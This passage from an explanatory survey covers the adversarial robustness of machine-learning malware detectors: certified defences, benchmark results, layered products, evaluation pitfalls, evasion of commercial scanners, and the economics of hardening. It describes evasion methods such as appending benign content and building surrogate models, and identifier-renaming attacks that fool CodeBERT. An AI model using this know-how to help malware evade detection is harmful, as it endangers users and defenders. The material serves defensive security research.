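| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |

The medians are close to the formula's maximum, so certifying more requires deleting more of the file. But accuracy drops sharply once only one byte in a thousand remains. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the median of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a file.

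A defender can get larger certificates for one class by favouring it. Attackers rarely want a benign file to look malicious, so Huang and colleagues lowered the share of votes needed for a malware verdict. This raised the median certificate for malware to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. According to the theory behind the formula, a certificate that large requires the detector to flag a file when only about 5% of its copies look malicious.

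The certificate is also probabilistic. A file has too many possible deletions to check them all, so RS-Del estimates $\mu$ from a sample, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

### Voting by parts

Gibert and colleagues cut a file into consecutive parts of equal size, classify each part separately and take a majority vote. DRSM, by Saha and colleagues, does something similar after padding or trimming each file to a fixed length. The certificate is exact because the detector classifies every part instead of a random sample.

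Suppose a detector classifies each of ten parts of a fixed-length file, giving eight votes for malware and two for benign. The attacker replaces one continuous block of bytes, called a patch. If the patch touches two parts, it can at worst change two malware votes to benign, which leaves six to four for malware. If it touches three, the vote can be tied at five to five. Gibert and colleagues count a tie as malware, so their detector would still catch the file, but a detector that counts ties as benign would miss it. If the patch touches four parts, the vote can become six to four for benign, and both detectors would miss the file.

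Each part that the patch touches can reduce the lead by two votes. With parts of $z$ bytes, a patch of $s$ bytes can touch at most $\Delta=\lceil s/z\rceil+1$ of them, so the malware verdict is certain if

$$n_m-n_b\ \ge\ 2\Delta$$

where $n_m$ and $n_b$ are the votes for malware and benign. For example, a patch of 1,000 bytes can touch up to three parts of 512 bytes.

If the detector reads a fixed length, it ignores bytes appended to a file that already fills that length. In a shorter file, appended bytes replace padding and act like any other patch. If the detector reads the whole file, they form new parts, which can vote benign without changing the original votes. Each new benign vote reduces the malicious lead by one, whereas changing an existing vote reduces it by two. If the original count is eight malicious votes to two benign, six new parts can produce a tie, and a seventh can give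 benign a majority of nine to eight.

Gibert and colleagues therefore require a lead of only $\Delta$ against appended bytes. This is enough if the new bytes start a new part, but the lead can be one vote too small if the last part was only partly full. Suppose the vote is six to four for malware, and the last part, half full, votes for malware. Appending 512 bytes gives $\Delta=2$, so the rule certifies the file. But the new bytes can flip the last part's vote and also create another part that votes benign, which makes the vote five to six. The error matters little in a file with hundreds of parts, and filling the last part beforehand prevents it.

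Bytes inserted in the middle of a file would normally shift everything after them and change many parts at once. Gibert and colleagues prevent this by padding each section of the program to a whole number of parts before classifying it, so a new section leaves the other parts as they were. The table gives the certified accuracy of their version of MalConv, with parts of 512 bytes:

| Size of the change, relative to the original file | One patch | Added bytes |
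|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | 0% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Without any attack, the detector's accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 97.0% for ordinary MalConv.

These percentages are far higher than RS-Del's 0.06%, but they apply only to changes within one continuous block, whereas RS-Del's edits can be anywhere. A file of 250,000 bytes has 489 parts of up to 512 bytes. Even if all of them vote for malware, an attacker could in theory reverse the verdict by changing one byte in each of 245 parts, about 0.1% of the file. Attacks that rewrite instructions spread their changes through the code in this way.

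### Certified sizes and real edits

Huang and colleagues' main result is a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes. They point out that fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches in a widely used set of signature rules, so edits of this size can matter in practice. Attacks on neural networks usually make larger edits. Kreuk and colleagues added 500 to 999 bytes, Kolosnjaji and colleagues added up to 10,000, and a packer can replace most of a file. In Huang and colleagues' tests, four of six published attacks went well beyond the certified distance.

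An attack outside the certified range may still fail. RS-Del had the lowest attack success rate of the tested detectors for four of the six attacks, and it cut the success rate of a code-moving attack by 20 percentage points. But when Gibert and colleagues added 10,000 bytes to malware, RS-Del's detection rate fell from about 97% to 74%, while ordinary MalConv's fell only from 94% to 85%. However, they say they deleted just 3% of the bytes, whereas Huang and colleagues deleted at least 90%. If the 3% figure is not a misprint, they tested a version whose formula does not certify even a single edit.

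Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, compared 30 Windows detectors under attacks that ranged from rewriting the old MS-DOS header to injecting megabytes of benign content. Their robustness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the detection rate across attacks of increasing size:

| Network | No smoothing | Random deletion | Voting by fixed-size parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBDnn | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
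| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Smoothing made the two strongest networks easier to evade and the two weakest harder to evade. Ponte and colleagues suggest that injected pieces of benign programs add votes for the benign class. The test should have favoured the smoothed detectors, because the attacks were optimised against other models. These scores do not contradict the certificates, which do not cover changes this large, and *EXE-Bench* did not measure certified accuracy. Random deletion was also slow, since classifying 100 copies took MalConv one to two seconds per file on an ordinary processor, compared with about 0.02 seconds without smoothing.

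A certificate can match real edits more closely if it counts units larger than bytes. Huang and colleagues also tried grouping bytes into machine instructions, so that rewriting a whole instruction counts as one edit. For PDF files, Herzog and colleagues mention detectors by Chen and colleagues that are verified to resist the insertion of pages from benign documents. Such a guarantee is easier to relate to an attack than a byte count, but it still covers only the edits its designers listed.

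### Renamed identifiers in source code

*Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to the names in source code. Its method, ENBECOME, makes many copies of a piece of code and randomly inserts, replaces or deletes characters in 90% of its identifiers, such as variable names. It changes every occurrence of a name in the same way, so the program should work as before unless two names become identical. The model then classifies each copy, and a vote over the results decides the final label. The method needs no retraining or access to the model's weights.

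In defect-detection tests, ENBECOME cut the average attack success rate from 42.4% to 9.7% and lowered accuracy by only 0.29%. Its certificate is much weaker than these results suggest, because it covers only 1.63 renamed identifiers on average, and an attacker can rename every variable in a function without changing its behaviour. In Han and colleagues' own example, renaming two identifiers, `nbits` and `inverse`, is enough to make CodeBERT miss a defect. The certificate also doesn't cover changes to the code's structure.

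## What do laboratory results say about deployed detectors?

Most published success rates come from attacks on a single model, but an anti-virus product combines several methods. Signatures catch known malware, and a list of known harmless files prevents some false alarms. Reputation services check where a file came from and how many people have it. Files that pass these checks may go to one or more models and then to a sandbox, and a few reach human analysts. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues therefore ask researchers to consider the whole system when they describe an attack.

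### Several layers of defence

Suppose an attack gets 90 of 100 malicious files past a static model. If signatures catch 50 of those 90 and a sandbox catches 20 more, only 20 evade the whole product. Multiplying the attack's success rates against each layer can underestimate how many files get through, because the layers may fail on the same files. For example, packing can hide malicious code from both signatures and a static model.

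Facebook's spam detection also differs from the usual experiment in what the attacker can observe. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, explained that the system's first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response depends on several layers and can arrive late, so a spammer may not know what caused it, whereas attacks such as BADGER need a clear answer to every query.

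Vendors publish little about how their products work, so Ponte and colleagues built a stand-in for their study of compound detectors. Their system, OBELISK, examines Windows files in three layers:

- 236 signatures and a list of known Windows files, which take hundredths of a second;
- decision trees that use EMBER's features, which take a fraction of a second;
- a transformer that reads a report of the program's behaviour in an emulator, which takes several seconds.

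Ponte and colleagues attacked OBELISK with altered versions of 700 malicious files, made by injecting parts of benign programs or adding bytes at the end. In the standard version, signatures alone stopped about 75% of the attacks. When the attacker knew the signatures and avoided triggering them, that share fell to about 25%. Testing only the decision trees would not have revealed this protection or how much it depends on keeping the signatures secret.

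The attacks targeted the first two layers or a surrogate, never the complete system, because waiting for the emulator after every query would have taken too long. An attacker with more time could do better. But OBELISK has no reputation service or human analysts, so a real product might catch files that OBELISK misses.

### Accuracy, speed and robustness

Running every file in an emulator is slow, so some versions of OBELISK let the decision trees settle the clear cases. If $p$ is their estimate of the probability that a file is malware and $\delta$ is a small cutoff, the rule is

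$$p\le\delta:\ \text{benign},\qquad p\ge 1-\delta:\ \text{malicious},\qquad \text{otherwise: run the emulator}$$

A file with $p$ = 0.03 passes as benign when $\delta$ = 0.037, the largest cutoff tested, but goes to the emulator when $\delta$ = 0.003. The standard version has no lower cutoff, so it runs in the emulator every file that the first two layers have not classified as known or malicious.

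The standard version resisted attacks best overall but took at least four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as the others. The fastest version to train used the largest cutoff and trained each layer only on files that earlier layers had left undecided. It detected about 96% of unaltered malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. But its last layer was trained on only 3,373 reports, compared with 67,611 in the standard version, and it stopped almost no attacks that got past the first two layers.

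A vendor doesn't have to choose between these extremes. With a cutoff of 0.003 and full training data, OBELISK was fast and nearly as robust as the standard version, although training took more than 100 hours. Failed attacks also slow the system down, because the altered files are larger and more of them reach the emulator.

*EXE-Bench*, the comparison of 30 static Windows detectors by Ponte and colleagues, measured similar trade-offs between single models. All the detectors learned from files dated 2017 or earlier. The table gives four scores from 0 to 1, where the first two are F1 scores and "later files" are from 2019 to 2022:

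| Detector | Ordinary test | Later files | Robustness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on EMBER's features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDnn, a byte-level network | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| ResNet18, which reads the file as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The four score almost the same on the ordinary test, so a buyer who saw only that column could easily choose a detector that degrades quickly or is easy to evade. The speed score is $e^{-t}$, where $t$ is the average number of seconds per file, so 0.87 means about 0.14 seconds and 0.98 about 0.02. The decision trees are slower because they have to extract features, but most users would not notice the difference.

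BBDnn's robustness may partly reflect the choice of attacks. It reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a file, so much of the injected content may lie past that point. The overall ranking also depends on giving the four scores equal weight. If speed were excluded, one version of BBDnn that uses random deletion would rise from 22nd to fourth.

### Tests that inflate accuracy

Even a test of a complete system can mislead if the data are unrealistic. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) identifies ten pitfalls in machine learning for security that can lead researchers to overestimate how well a system works, and finds them common in published research.

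Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, studied two such problems in tests of Android detectors: unrealistic shares of malware and training on apps newer than those in the test. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*'s extended version, repeated the work on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. The table shows DREBIN's F1 score, out of 100, with the same share of malware in training and testing:

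| How the apps were divided | 10% malware | 90% malware |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 85 | 98 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–2018 | 47 | 80 |

When a realistic 10% of the apps were malware, the detector scored 47 if it was trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, and 85 if the apps were divided at random. A random split usually puts some members of each malware family in the training data, which makes the rest of the family easier to recognise. In practice, a detector also has to detect families that did not exist when it was trained. The score of 47 may be too low for a well-maintained product, though, because the detector went four years without retraining.

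The share of malware matters because it changes the number of false alarms per correct detection. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of benign apps. Among 10,000 apps of which 1,000 are malicious, it makes 900 correct detections and 450 false alarms, for an F1 score of 77. If 9,000 are malicious, the same detector makes 8,100 correct detections and only 50 false alarms, and its score rises to 94.

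The right share of malware in a test set depends on the files the detector will scan. Kan and colleagues found estimates of 6% to 16% for Android apps and chose 10%, but they note that malware makes up most of the files in some records of software downloads. If a paper reports both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, a reader can recalculate the number of false alarms for another setting, because neither rate depends on the share of malware.

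Time can also bias a test against a detector. If the benign and malicious apps come from different years, the detector may learn to recognise new Android functions instead of malicious behaviour. In one test with mismatched periods, DREBIN scored 30, lower than in the realistic test.

An attack's success rate may overstate how much it helps an attacker with new malware, because the detector may already miss much of that malware. Suppose an attack gets 80% of detected malware past a detector. If the detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious apps in a random split, the attack lets 720 of them evade detection. If it catches only 500 of 1,000 newer malicious apps, the attack lets 400 evade detection, and the 500 that the detector misses needed no changes.

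### Uncertain labels and missing files

Researchers often label apps by counting how many anti-virus scanners flag them. Kan and colleagues, using the same rule as Pierazzi and colleagues, left out apps flagged by one to three scanners, which made up about 9% of the collection they drew from. A deployed detector has to judge those apps too. If it correctly classified 95% of the clear cases but only 60% of these doubtful ones, its overall accuracy would be about 92%.

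The remaining labels can still be wrong after doubtful cases are left out. If every scanner misses a malicious app, the dataset lists it as benign. A new detector that correctly flags the app is then scored as raising a false alarm, while one that also misses it is counted as correct.

Files that a tool can't process raise a similar problem, as with the Android apps that Pierazzi and colleagues could not edit. OBELISK's emulator failed on about 22% of the training files. Ponte and colleagues left failed files out of the test as well, so that an arbitrary default verdict would not distort their comparison. A deployed product can't leave files out, because it must either let each file run or block it.

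Suppose a detector can't process 200 of 1,000 malicious files and 200 of 1,000 benign ones. On the rest, it detects 96% of the malware and wrongly flags 1% of the benign files. If it lets the files it can't process run, its overall detection rate is 77%. If it blocks them, the detection rate is 97%, but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 21%.

### Attacks on commercial products

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, tested the static scanners of 11 anti-virus products. They altered parts of malware files and recorded how the verdicts changed, to estimate which bytes each verdict depended on. For about 93% of the files, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 bytes. They then trained a separate model for each product to predict these bytes in new files. The models gave the same verdict as the products 97% of the time, and attacks guided by the models evaded detection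 84% of the time on average.

These results may explain why an attack that works on a research model can fail against a product. Adding benign content to a file can outweigh the malicious evidence in a model such as MalConv, but if a scanner looks for a few particular bytes, those bytes are still there. However, EvadeDroid had considerable success against commercial Android scanners by adding benign code.

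The 84% applies only to static scanning. The full products can also monitor running programs and consult cloud services, which may catch files the scanner missed. Yang and colleagues also concentrated on malware whose detection depends on a small number of bytes. Changing those bytes can break the malware, which would make the evasion useless to a criminal. Even so, the result suggests hiding a product's rules gives limited protection when attackers can test files on their own copy. Seven months later, agreement between the models and the products had fallen by only 1.6%.

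In 2019, researchers who had studied Cylance's anti-virus software got malware past its machine-learning model by appending benign text from a computer game. Ponte and colleagues cite the vulnerability notice as evidence that partial knowledge of a commercial system can be enough to evade it.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

An attack can work on a product even if criminals don't use it. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly guess or use simple tricks. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that adversarial examples had caused any of them. A security company gave them data from its deep-learning detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike its training data, and a sample of the others used tricks known for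 decades.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a successful attack could leave the detector confident that a page was harmless, and the page would then not appear among the uncertain ones. Incident reports have a similar gap, since a malicious file doesn't show how its author chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge in their talk that they cannot yet prove real attackers do not compute gradients.

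Their economic argument is stronger. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that building a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious traces costs more than the optimisation. He also asked why a vendor should prioritise adversarial examples when many attacks that are more common already get past detectors. Kaya and colleagues' results fit this view, since about half of the unaltered malware on users' machines escaped detection.

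Research papers rarely measure these costs. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none included human labour. Attack papers usually count queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an optimisation algorithm. If queries are easy to make and time is short, a criminal might prefer the third-placed team's approach.

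Evidence that criminals rarely compute gradients doesn't show that they rarely produce adversarial malware, because attacks don't require gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies to Apruzzese and colleagues that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones. GAMMA and the other genetic algorithms work in much the same way. Attackers also don't have to develop their own tools once someone publishes a working one, and Ponte and colleagues report that stable open-source tools already exist for attacking static Windows detectors.

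The practicality of an attack also depends on the system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies detectors of malicious network traffic, points out that outsiders normally cannot query such detectors or see their gradients. It considers the most practical threat to be simple changes made without feedback. An anti-virus scanner is more exposed, because an attacker can often install the product and test files on it privately.

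### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not build robust models yet. Raff, who also led the work on MalConv, is now at the security company CrowdStrike. The paper compares the expected cost of errors with and without hardening. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy lost through hardening and $p$ now the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. If every attack fools the ordinary model, and the hardened model judges attacks as accurately as other inputs, the two models cost the same when

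$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p=\big(c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p\big)(1-A+z)$$

Solving for $z$ gives the largest loss of accuracy that hardening can justify:

$$z=\frac{p\,c_a A}{(1-p)\,c_n+p\,c_a}$$

If a model is 95% accurate, attacks make up 1% of inputs and both kinds of error cost the same, $z$ is 0.95 percentage points, so hardening is worthwhile only if accuracy stays above 94.05%. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, hardening is worthwhile even if accuracy falls by up to about 8.7 points.

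The answer therefore depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do, both of which are hard to measure. The 2023 preprint of the same paper notes that academics staged many of the attacks described as "real-world", with no malicious purpose. These prove that an attack is possible, but not how often criminals carry it out. That frequency could also change, because attackers may turn to adversarial methods once defenders block easier attacks.

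The formula overestimates the benefit of hardening because some attacks still fool hardened models, as they did in Lucas and colleagues' tests. It also leaves out the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily be 100 to over 1,000 times higher for a robust model. But the difference can be much smaller, as it was for the monthly updates of AdvDA, the Windows detector that adapts to drift.
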